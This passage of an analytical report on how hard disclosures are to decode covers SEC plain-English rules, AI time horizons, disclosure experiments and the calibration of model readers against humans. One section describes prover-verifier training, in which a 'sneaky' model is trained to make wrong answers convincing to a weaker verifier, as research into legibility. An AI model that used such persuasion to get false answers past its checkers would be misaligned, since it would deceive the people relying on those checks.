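A regulator can put off deciding which reader counts by setting rules for the text. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's rule *Plain English Disclosure* (1998) requires companies to write the cover page, summary and risk factors of a prospectus in plain English. When the commission proposed the rule, it complained that prospectuses often used language "foreign to all but financial or legal experts".

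FindLaw's *New SEC Plain English Disclosure Rules* lists the main principles: short sentences, concrete everyday words, the active voice, tables or bullet lists where possible, and no jargon or double negatives. An official can check most of these without timing readers. But the four crucial clauses of the long contract could satisfy all of them and still be hard to understand, because the reader has to find the clauses and connect them.

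Another part of the same regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Presentation of information in prospectuses* (2014), bars a company from arranging required information in a way that obscures it. If the contract were a prospectus and the danger were something it had to disclose, scattering the clauses could break this rule. A court would still have to decide which reader the danger must be obscured from, since an engineer might connect the clauses while an ordinary investor didn't.

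### Experts and pooled effort

Many people learn what a disclosure contains from someone who has read it, such as an analyst, a journalist or a consumer group. This is the best argument for using an expert's budget, which also lets the sender keep exact technical terms. But the expert's knowledge has to reach the buyer. If the contract is private, no journalist will see it, and a buyer who values the answer at $5 won't hire an engineer for a week.

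If the engineer's week of work cost $4,000, each of the 100,000 buyers would owe only four cents. But every buyer would prefer that somebody else paid, most of them don't know each other, and the seller may forbid them to share the contract. Pooled effort is a fair reference budget only where buyers can organise and everyone gets the result.

Pooling also helps more with some kinds of work than others. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, doesn't count searching a 10-million-word text for a hidden fact as a long task, because many people could search it in parallel. Buyers could divide the pages of the long contract the same way, although the buyer who read about the alloy wouldn't know it mattered until another buyer reported the supplier's name. But 100,000 buyers together would solve a time-lock puzzle no sooner than the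 one with the fastest computer would alone.

### Polynomial time and a single contract

A standard based on any polynomial-time reader needs no facts about buyers and doesn't depend on which ordinary computer is used. It works for designing ciphers, but for two reasons it can't be used to judge a single contract of fixed length.

Any search of a fixed document takes at most some fixed number of steps. Trying every 128-bit key, for example, takes at most 2¹²⁸ steps, and a constant counts as a polynomial. By this reasoning, a polynomial-time reader can decode every document that determines its answer, including one that would take longer than the age of the universe to decode.

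The rate at which decoding work grows with length is a property of a series of documents, and one document can belong to many series. Suppose the long contract has 200 pages. In one series, every longer version just adds irrelevant pages, so the work grows in proportion to length. In another, the reader has one case to follow at 200 pages, and every 50 extra pages double the number of cases, so a 700-page version has 1,024 and a 2,200-page version has about a trillion. Judged by growth, the contract is easy as a member of the first series and hard as a member of the second, although its 200 pages are identical in both. Judging the contract itself therefore requires a budget stated as a number of steps or hours.

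### The total cost of a clearer text

Adding up everyone's time avoids part of the problem, because someone can then compare two versions of a disclosure without deciding how long a reader ought to spend. If a lawyer spends 40 hours on a clearer text and 100,000 readers each save 10 minutes, the readers save about 16,700 hours in total, or more than 400 for each hour the lawyer spent. The rewriting would break even with only 240 readers.

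Converting the hours to money usually doesn't change the result. At $400 an hour the lawyer costs $16,000, while the readers' time is worth about $333,000 at $20 an hour. But the seller pays the $16,000, receives none of the savings, and may also lose sales if the clearer text reveals a danger. A seller may therefore refuse to do the work even though it would save readers far more than it costs.

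The total leaves out what readers learn. If most of them would have given up on the old text, the new one saves them little time, but it may keep them from buying an unsafe product. If the new text prevents 1,000 losses of $1,000 each, the benefit is $1 million, three times the value of the saved hours. A small saving of time can also be useless, because a buyer with one hour still can't finish a five-hour text that has been cut by 10 minutes.

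Adding up readers' time can also favour a change that excludes some of them. Suppose a new layout saves 99,000 readers 10 minutes each but adds 10 hours each for 1,000 blind readers because their software can't process it. Total reading time still falls by 6,500 hours. A limit on the share of readers who can't decode the text would prevent this.

The argument would also require endless revision if followed without limit. Another 40 hours of work would be worthwhile if it saved each of the 100,000 readers one and a half seconds. Reducing the total time spent by writer and readers is a good reason to require an obvious improvement, but not every possible one.

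### A budget that includes an AI system

A buyer who can't spend a week on the contract might give it to an AI system. This seems realistic, since many people already use such systems to read for them, but the reference budget would then depend on how quickly the systems improve.

METR's measure of this is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, that a system is predicted to complete half the time. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the AI system on the same tasks, and fit a curve of roughly this form:

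P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the system's horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. The horizon measures how hard a task is, and the system usually works several times faster than a person.

The last column below applies the formula to a 40-hour task, such as decoding the contract. It uses β = 1 for every system, whereas METR fits β separately for each.

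| System | 50% time horizon | Chance on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 3.5 minutes | 0.15% |
| o3 (2025) | about 110 minutes | 4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 hours | at least 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about a work week | 50% |

The figure for o3 comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra is second-hand, from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a news report on the update and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

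At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. If that growth continued, a system with a 400-hour horizon would be available a year later and would have a 91% chance of decoding the 40-hour contract. The same contract would then be judged disclosed rather than partly disclosed. To keep the chance at 50%, a seller would have to make the contract ten times as hard to decode each year.

### How far to trust the horizon

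A 50% chance of success is less useful to a buyer than it sounds. If the system guesses whenever it fails and doesn't report the failure, its answer is right 75% of the time and gives her 0.19 bits, less than she would get from reading the contract herself for an hour. If it reports its failures, it gives her 0.5 bits. Asking again may not help, because on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

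The horizons are also too uncertain to show how many hours a system adds to a buyer's budget. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative analysis. But an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With such an error, a horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92.

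A system's rate of progress also varies with the length of the task. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. If documents behave like these mostly software-related tasks, a seller who pads a 3-minute disclosure to 30 minutes multiplies a person's work by ten but barely slows an AI system. Human and AI budgets therefore can't be converted at a fixed rate.

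Real work tends to be harder than test tasks. Naam calculates from companies' own data that AI systems reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). Hong tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

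Finding clauses in a contract may be easier than most of that work, because a reader can check each clause against the text. A closer comparison is a benchmark of questions about real spreadsheets and reports. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of those questions correctly on all five attempts. A standard that assumed AI help in late 2026 would therefore have to allow for frequent errors.

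### Unequal access

Buyers don't all have the same AI help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Reading one contract would take far less AI, but buyers who can pay for more attempts and better systems will decode more.

Some systems aren't for sale. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's staff were using internal models the company hadn't released. Those who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

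If the reference budget included the best system in existence, a company could disclose something that only its own staff could decode. A seller could also try many drafts of a contract on public systems and publish one that all those systems misread. A safer standard would include only tools that most of the intended audience already uses, at a price that makes sense for the decision. For a buyer with $5 to gain, that probably means a free or very cheap system.

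The total-cost argument still applies if a seller argues that every buyer can now ask an AI system to decode the contract. If each of 100,000 buyers spends 50 cents doing so, they spend $50,000 in total. The seller could run the same system once, have an engineer check the answer, and print it on the first page.

### Which date to use

The computational budget that matters to a buyer is the one she had when she decided to buy. Suppose a woman bought the product in 2023 after reading the long contract for an hour. If a court judged the contract by what AI systems could decode in 2027, the same wording would become an honest disclosure, although she knew no more when she paid. A seller could exploit such a rule by hiding the facts in a time-lock puzzle that can't be solved until after the sale.

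The seller's fault depends on what the seller could foresee when sending the contract, as it does for vulnerable groups under Article 5(3). A court shouldn't blame a seller who sent a contract in 2023 for failing to use a summarising tool that appeared in 2026. The same rule protects senders when readers' budgets fall. A company that stored a clear report in a common file format in 1990 did nothing wrong, even if few people can open the file today. An archivist checking whether the report is still readable has to use today's budget, but the result doesn't show whether the company was honest.

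Many documents stay in use for years. A seller who gives the 2023 contract to a new buyer in 2027 is making a new disclosure, so the computational budget of 2027 applies. The new buyer may have an AI system that can find the danger, so the contract hides it less effectively. But the same system could also help the seller write a clear warning in minutes.

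## Measuring extraction cost with human and model readers

A reference budget of one hour is meaningful only once it is known what readers can learn from a document in that time. Researchers can test this on people or on AI models, which are faster and cheaper but may not make the same mistakes.

### A basic protocol

To measure how hard the long contract is to decode, a researcher could proceed as follows:

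1. Write pairs of contracts that differ only in the brittleness temperature in the appendix, so that one product in each pair is safe and the other is not.
2. Prepare each contract in two presentations with the same content, such as the original and a version whose first page states the answer and lists the clauses behind it.
3. Assign each reader at random to one contract, one presentation and one time limit.
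4. Ask her whether the product is safe and how sure she is.
5. Plot the share of correct answers against the time limit, with a separate curve for each presentation.

The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Time limit | Original contract | With a line on the first page |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% | 95% |
| 15 minutes | 60% | 97% |
| 60 minutes | 90% | 98% |

Readers need about an hour to reach 90% accuracy with the original but at most five minutes with the other version, an excess of roughly 55 minutes. With 200 readers in each of the six cells, a 90% score has a standard error of about two percentage points. For a model, the researcher would limit tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, instead of minutes.

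The curve gives only an upper limit on extraction cost, because there may be a faster method that none of these readers used. It also leaves out the work of thinking of the question, because asking readers whether a product is safe prompts them to look for clauses about danger. Mixing the important question in with ten others would make the test more like ordinary reading.

Study participants and real readers also differ in motivation. A researcher can pay for right answers and keep people at their desks for an hour, but a buyer with $5 to gain may give the contract two minutes. A second group that chooses its own reading time would show how much of the available time people use. Prior knowledge is easier to correct for. A group that answers without seeing the contract gives a baseline, which the researcher can subtract, as in the calculation of V-information.

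Accuracy scores also don't separate readers who know they are guessing from readers who are confidently wrong, so in step 4 the researcher asks readers how sure they are. Because the researcher assigns presentations at random, readers can't infer anything about the sender from a difficult one. In a market they might be able to, and studying that requires an experiment in which senders choose their own presentations.

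### Senders who could complicate a true report

In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) ran such an experiment with 294 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 30 rounds, a computer paired them at random, one as sender and the other as receiver. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but could choose how many numbers the report contained, from 1 to 20. A one-number report showed the secret number itself. For a longer report, the computer generated whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number, so a 3 might appear as 7, −9, 4 and 1.

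The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, and senders earned more when the guesses were high. After each round, both saw the true number, the length of the report and the guess. The sender could always have sent a single number, so none of the complexity in the reports was needed to disclose it.

Senders used five or fewer numbers in less than half of their reports. When the secret number was 1 or 2, over 72% of reports had at least 15 numbers, and when it was 9 or 10, over 72% had five or fewer. If receivers had been suspicious enough of long reports, unravelling would have led every sender with a secret number above 1 to report it plainly.

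The median guess was correct for every secret number, so most receivers could do the sums. But the average guess was 1.18 too high when the secret number was 1 and 0.94 too high when it was 2, which made long reports profitable for senders with bad news. This continued through thirty rounds of feedback. Receivers got somewhat better at handling long reports, while senders whose number was 1 learned to use them more.

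Receivers also made mistakes when the report was just the secret number. Their average guess was still off by 0.24, which can't be due to arithmetic. Jin and colleagues suggest that some receivers were confused and that others guessed high on purpose, to reward a sender who had been straightforward about a low number. Any test of extraction cost therefore needs a plain version, because some errors have nothing to do with decoding.

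After the game, 160 of the participants took an arithmetic test that comes close to the basic protocol. Each added up four sets of 20 numbers. Every total from 1 to 10 was equally likely, and no sender chose how many numbers to show. On average, participants got 67% right, or about 72.5% excluding answers that ran over the time limit. Stating the total outright conveys 3.32 bits. A predictor who assigns a 72.5% probability to the reader's answer and splits the rest evenly among the other nine totals gains about 1.6 bits, so a table of 20 numbers gives these readers at least that much information.

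### Knowing that complexity is bad news

The participants' stated beliefs mostly count against the idea that receivers guessed high because they were naive about why senders write long reports. When asked about reports of 16 to 20 numbers, participants said the secret number behind them averaged 2.5. It averaged 3.6, and receivers had guessed 4.2. Only 12.6% of participants overestimated the average.

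Overconfidence is a better explanation. In the arithmetic test, 33.8% of participants overestimated how many answers they had got right. Suppose a receiver quickly adds up a long report and gets 7. She should doubt her sum, because senders rarely hide a 7. If she is too sure of her arithmetic, she guesses 7 anyway, even though she knows that long reports usually mean low numbers.

Jin and colleagues tested both explanations in a model of how receivers guess. The table shows how far the average guess was above or below the secret number when reports were long:

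| | Low numbers | Middle numbers | High numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual guesses | +0.77 | +0.10 | −0.89 |
| Model with arithmetic errors only | +0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 |
| Model with naivety added | +0.73 | −0.15 | −1.55 |
| Model with overconfidence added | +0.75 | +0.02 | −0.90 |

Adding overconfidence to the model makes it fit the data much better, but the comparison may overstate the improvement. The basic model gives everyone the same average error rate, whereas many people who trusted their sums were good at arithmetic and right to trust them. The participants also had no financial reason to report their beliefs carefully.

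In another test, the researchers told 70 participants how often each total would come up, with the same skew towards low numbers as in the game. They still overestimated a total of 1 by 0.95 on average, compared with 1.33 in the game. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was small. If warnings about senders' motives help this little, shortening the report is probably the better remedy.

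Jin and colleagues also suggest offering receivers a calculator for a fee. The amount receivers pay would put a monetary value on the effort of decoding, but overconfident receivers would pay too little, so the amount would understate how much the calculator could help them.

### Does computational hardness predict human difficulty?

Adding 20 numbers is tedious, but computer scientists would call it easy. The problems they call hard may not be the ones people struggle with. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* treats this as an open empirical question, because nobody has a formal description of how the brain computes.

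Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, tested people on the knapsack problem, in which a player has to find the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every case. Twenty people tried eight such problems twice each, with four minutes per attempt, and earned more the closer they came to the best possible value.

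The Sahni-k scale rates the difficulty of a knapsack problem by how many items a player has to choose by trial before a "greedy" method can finish correctly. The greedy method keeps adding whichever item has the most value per unit of weight. Suppose the weight limit is 10 and there are three items, one worth 10 that weighs 6 and two that are each worth 8 and weigh 5. The greedy method takes the first item, has no room for another, and ends with a value of 10. The best set is the other two, worth 16. The player finds it if she tries each item in turn as a starting point and then continues greedily, so this problem has a difficulty of 1.

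Participants found the best set in 37.4% of attempts. The rate ranged from 2.7% for the hardest problem to 74.4% for the easiest, and it fell as Sahni-k rose. Murawski and Bossaerts report the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Meloso, Copic and Bossaerts, in which 124 people attempted the same problems.

How well people did also depends greatly on what a researcher counts as success. Most attempts missed the best set, but the average attempt reached 97.4% of its value, and the average was even higher on the problems that fewer people solved. Such a result could satisfy an investor who needs a good portfolio, but not the buyer of the unsafe product, because a nearly right answer about safety may still be wrong.

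Time spent was a poor guide to what people achieved. Those who spent longer got more value on average but were no more likely to find the best set. Most of them kept searching long after the average gain had fallen to zero. *Not so smart?*, a later experiment with the same eight problems, reports in its subtitle that "smart" drugs increased cognitive effort but lowered its quality. A researcher who records only how long people read a contract could therefore mistake unproductive effort for extraction.

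Murawski and Bossaerts also conclude that people who found the best set mostly didn't realise it, because 31.2% of them failed on their second attempt. That seems too strong, since more than two-thirds succeeded again, but some people evidently found the answer without recognising or remembering it. In every problem at least one person found the answer quickly, so the fastest reader in a sample can be a very bad guide to the typical one.

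### Hard problems at a very small scale

Sahni-k works only for knapsack problems, and only after someone has solved them. Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, tested a more general measure. They gave people yes-or-no versions of two problems and compared the results with earlier data on a third:

| Problem | Size | Time limit | Accuracy |
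|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a route through all the cities within a given length? | 20 cities | 40 seconds | 85% |
| Can one set of true-or-false choices satisfy every clause? | 5 choices | 110 seconds | 87% |
| Can a knapsack reach a given value within its weight limit? | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% |

The measure depends on how strict the requirements are. If the route is allowed to be very long, almost any route will do, and if it must be very short, clearly none will. Computers take longest between these extremes, near the point where a random problem is about as likely to have a solution as not. One can locate that region without first solving the problem.

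People were less accurate near that point in all three tasks. In the route and clause tasks, which let people stop when they liked, they also spent an estimated 5 and 16 seconds longer there, respectively. People who spent more time therefore tended to be less accurate, because hard problems take longer. This gives researchers a good reason to assign reading times at random instead of comparing fast readers with slow ones.

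In the clause task, each additional clause slowed people down but didn't significantly affect their accuracy. Long text and interlocking requirements may therefore need different remedies. A reader with enough time can get through extra text, but she can still fail to work out requirements that depend on one another.

These problems are small enough for a computer to check every possibility almost instantly, since six items have 64 possible subsets and five true-or-false choices have 32 combinations. The experiments show that the features that slow computers down on large problems also cause errors in people on small ones. They don't show how long anyone would need to decode a contract, which isn't a random problem and usually doesn't include an explanation of how its clauses fit together.

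### Training models to write for a weaker reader

AI researchers have used weaker models as readers for several years, mainly to make stronger models explain their answers. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained a "prover" model to solve school mathematics problems so that a smaller "verifier" model could check its solutions. The prover sometimes had to argue for a wrong answer, so the verifier learned to spot bad arguments while the prover learned to write arguments that could withstand checking. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports that people with limited time also found the resulting solutions easier to check.

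The training lowered the prover's accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the prover got 60% of the problems right, while a model trained only to be correct got 80%. Kirchner and colleagues called this difference the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee avoid the tax by using two models. A solver works out the answer, and a translator then rewrites the solution so that a weaker verifier can check it, keeping the same answer. A "sneaky" translator, which knows the right answer, tries to make a wrong one convincing. The verifier trains on the output of both. On 1,024 test problems, the accuracies were:

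| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and explain together | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and its versions became shorter and more structured over training. Kim and Lee caution that the single model could not reason before writing its proof, which may partly explain its poor score.

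Such a translator could help an outsider produce the easier version that the cheapest-form test requires. But Kim and Lee's translator only has to preserve the final answer, so it could drop every other fact in the solution. In a contract, those facts would include the price and delivery terms. Kim and Lee also didn't test the translator on people, and they saw little improvement in the solutions' readability when they tried an even smaller verifier.

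### When the person does the checking

Zhang and colleagues assume instead that a person does the checking and sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose an organiser is checking an AI model's claim that a conference schedule has no clashes. The organiser checks one randomly chosen requirement at a time and accepts the claim after enough checks have passed. If one of the schedule's 50 requirements is violated, each correctly performed check has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the violation.

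More checks protect better against false claims, but they also give the organiser more chances to reject a true one by mistake. Suppose each check exposes a false claim at least half the time, the organiser gets 3% of checks wrong, and the model always supplies what she asks for. By the paper's bounds, a false claim survives seven checks at most about 1.2% of the time, while a true one survives at least 81% of the time. With 14 checks, the figures are about 0.01% and 65%.

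Splitting a review into small checks helps only if each check is much easier than the whole review. In one example, five random checks of a matrix multiplication meet the paper's targets for both kinds of error, but redoing the multiplication with the same total effort doesn't. The example uses assumed figures for how tiring each task is. The paper's simulations used a second AI model as the checker, and the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others. Because the simulations didn't involve people, they can't measure what share of checks a tired organiser would get wrong.

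### AI buyers with a token limit

Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, comes closer to the basic protocol. Two simulated sellers offer subscriptions with monthly charges, usage fees, credits and setup costs. Each seller can present the same terms directly, with the clauses reordered, or as annual amounts and prices per 100 units, which the buyer has to convert. Ning padded the shorter versions so that all three had the same number of words. The buyer, the small language model Qwen3-8B, sees what each service is worth to it and picks one or neither.

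On 12 sets of terms, Ning varied how many tokens the model could use for reasoning:

| Reasoning limit | Best choice made |
|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 30% |
| 1,024 tokens | 50% |
| 8,192 tokens | 87% |

Guessing at random among three options would succeed about a third of the time, so 256 tokens were practically useless. These three points form a rough curve of extraction cost for an AI reader, but the curve combines all three presentations, so it doesn't show how much extra reasoning each one requires.

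Ning also tried two kinds of help, on 48 sets of terms and with the 256-token limit. The model made the best choice 84% of the time when it wrote a formula for each total price and a calculator did the rest, and 69% of the time when it received the correct totals and did the rest itself. Even with the calculator, the model could misread a contract. In one case, it left out charges, and the calculator correctly evaluated its formulas to get 129 and 162. The true totals were 166.8 and 288, and the buyer ended up with the worse offer.

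### What sellers do with a buyer's mistakes

Ning then calculated which prices and presentations would be profitable for sellers facing each kind of buyer. In the case Ning examined most closely, a seller facing the buyer with the calculator earned 17.7 units with direct wording, 28.2 with reordered clauses and 24.0 with amounts to convert. Reordered clauses were the most profitable, although Ning had labelled the presentation with amounts to convert the most complex.

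The buyer who received correct totals made more mistakes on the full range of offers than the buyer with the calculator, but it may do better in a market. In the worst outcome for buyers consistent with the sellers' incentives, it gained 53 units, compared with 33 for the buyer with the calculator. Only the mistakes of the buyer with the calculator made it profitable for sellers to charge a markup.

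This ranking is uncertain. When Ning recalculated the game with resampled sets of terms, the difference ranged from −13 to 34 units. The simulation also supplied the correct totals, which somebody would have to calculate and check in reality. But the basic point doesn't depend on the exact figures. An accuracy curve describes how well a reader handles the documents a researcher selected, and sellers will select different ones.

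Raising a reader's token budget removes many errors, but not necessarily the ones that sellers profit from. On the 12 sets of terms, the buyer with an 8,192-token budget was more accurate than the buyer with the calculator (87% against 82%), but its worst outcome was a loss of about 4 units, while the calculator buyer's worst outcome was a gain of 18.

### Product listings that changed for machines

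People and machines can also benefit differently from the same change in wording. Frey and Ethayarajh studied more than six million listings on the online marketplace Etsy. They asked an AI model whether it would select each product, then estimated how much V-information the listing's text gave about that decision. The text provided 0.645 bits for listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 0.143 bits more for later listings, out of a possible increase of 0.355 bits.

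For people, the estimated change was −0.015 bits (95% confidence interval −0.044 to 0.014). So the wording of listings seems to have become more informative to machines but hardly changed in how much it tells people. When the researchers had an AI model reword old listings, the gain was only 0.018 bits, which suggests that AI-written prose doesn't explain the rise for machines.

The two measurements share a unit but differ in method. The researchers trained a model to predict the decisions, but for the human figure they asked each participant how likely another person would be to guess her choice from the listing. Both figures concern what a reader decided to do, not a fact the seller disclosed. The word "junk" in a listing makes rejection easy to predict, even if the product is excellent. The results are therefore a warning that a model's score can rise without any benefit to people, but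 they don't measure a gap in extraction cost.

### Can a weaker model stand in for a person?

Model readers cost less than human readers. The basic protocol's 1,200 human readers would spend more than 500 hours on the contracts, which would cost over $10,000 at $20 an hour. Ning collected 33,048 model decisions in a little over six hours on one graphics processor.

A weak model and a hurried person may have the same accuracy for different reasons. Jin and colleagues' human receivers saw every number but added some of them wrongly. Ning's model buyer had a calculator to add the numbers, and failed when it left a charge out of the formula or wrote a formula the calculator couldn't use. Unusable formulas made up 14% of its answers. If a seller removed the need for arithmetic, the people would improve a great deal, but the model might not improve at all.

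Budgets also work differently for people and models. Ning's limit applied to the reasoning the model wrote after receiving the whole contract. A person with an hour to read it may never reach page 140. Padding a contract with irrelevant pages could therefore use up the person's time without using any of the model's reasoning budget. A person who can see a clock can also skip ahead, whereas the software stops the model's reasoning at the limit and prompts it for an answer.

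Models also react to features of presentation that a careful person might ignore. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that models judging answers favour some because of their position or length, or because the judging model wrote them. Frey and Ethayarajh cite experiments in which AI agents responded more strongly than people to nudges designed for people. Ning addressed the position effect by showing every pair of offers in both orders, which a human study should do too.

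Even a model that usually agrees with people can become misleading once senders know about it. Suppose that across many drafts of a contract, the model's scores correlate strongly with people's, at 0.8. A seller could still write 100 drafts with the same good model score and test them on a few customers to look for the one people understand worst. If scores are normally distributed, people's score on the worst draft would be about 1.5 standard deviations below what the model predicts. With a standard deviation of eight percentage points, that is a 12-point drop in accuracy that the model's score would not show.

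Prover-verifier training addresses part of this problem, because each round trains the verifier on the tricks the sneaky translator has found so far. In Kim and Lee's second round, the sneaky translator needed more training to find arguments that worked. But this only makes the verifier harder to fool, which doesn't stop a seller who wants to pass a readability test with a text that the model reads correctly and people don't.

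### What a valid calibration needs

None of these experiments gave people and models the same disclosures under matched limits. To calibrate a model reader, researchers would have to do that, and then check whether the model predicts the effect of changing the presentation. Agreement on average isn't enough, as these invented results show:

| Presentation | People with an hour | Model with 1,024 tokens |
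|---|---|---|
| Direct wording | 95% | 95% |
| Reordered clauses | 90% | 70% |
| Amounts to convert | 65% | 88% |

The averages for human and model readers differ by only one percentage point, and the two groups match exactly on direct wording. But a regulator who relied on the model would object to the reordered clauses and approve the amounts that people find hardest to convert.

The calibration also has to use many different documents. Ning's 7,776 decisions for each kind of buyer came from only 48 sets of terms, and decisions about the same terms tend to be right or wrong together, so Ning treated the sets as the units when estimating uncertainty. A study with thousands of readers and three contracts would mostly show what is peculiar to those contracts. Some of the documents should come from senders who were trying to confuse people while still getting a good score from the model, since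 a regulator will meet such documents as soon as the test has consequences for senders.

The human readers must have the same prior knowledge as the intended audience and something similar at stake. A model calibrated on engineers would rate contracts as understandable even when lay buyers can't follow them. Researchers should compare the model's confidence with the readers' as well as their accuracy, because Jin and colleagues' results suggest that much of the harm comes from readers who trust a wrong answer. If the model outputs "I don't know" where people feel sure, a deceptive contract will look merely difficult.

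A calibration applies to one version of a model with one set of instructions and one token limit. If the developer replaces the model, the researchers have to repeat at least part of the calibration. A regulator could keep its choice of model private, but sellers may work it out from which documents pass. Regularly testing published documents on new human readers would be more reliable. If those readers began to do worse than the model predicted, the regulator would know that its measure had stopped working.
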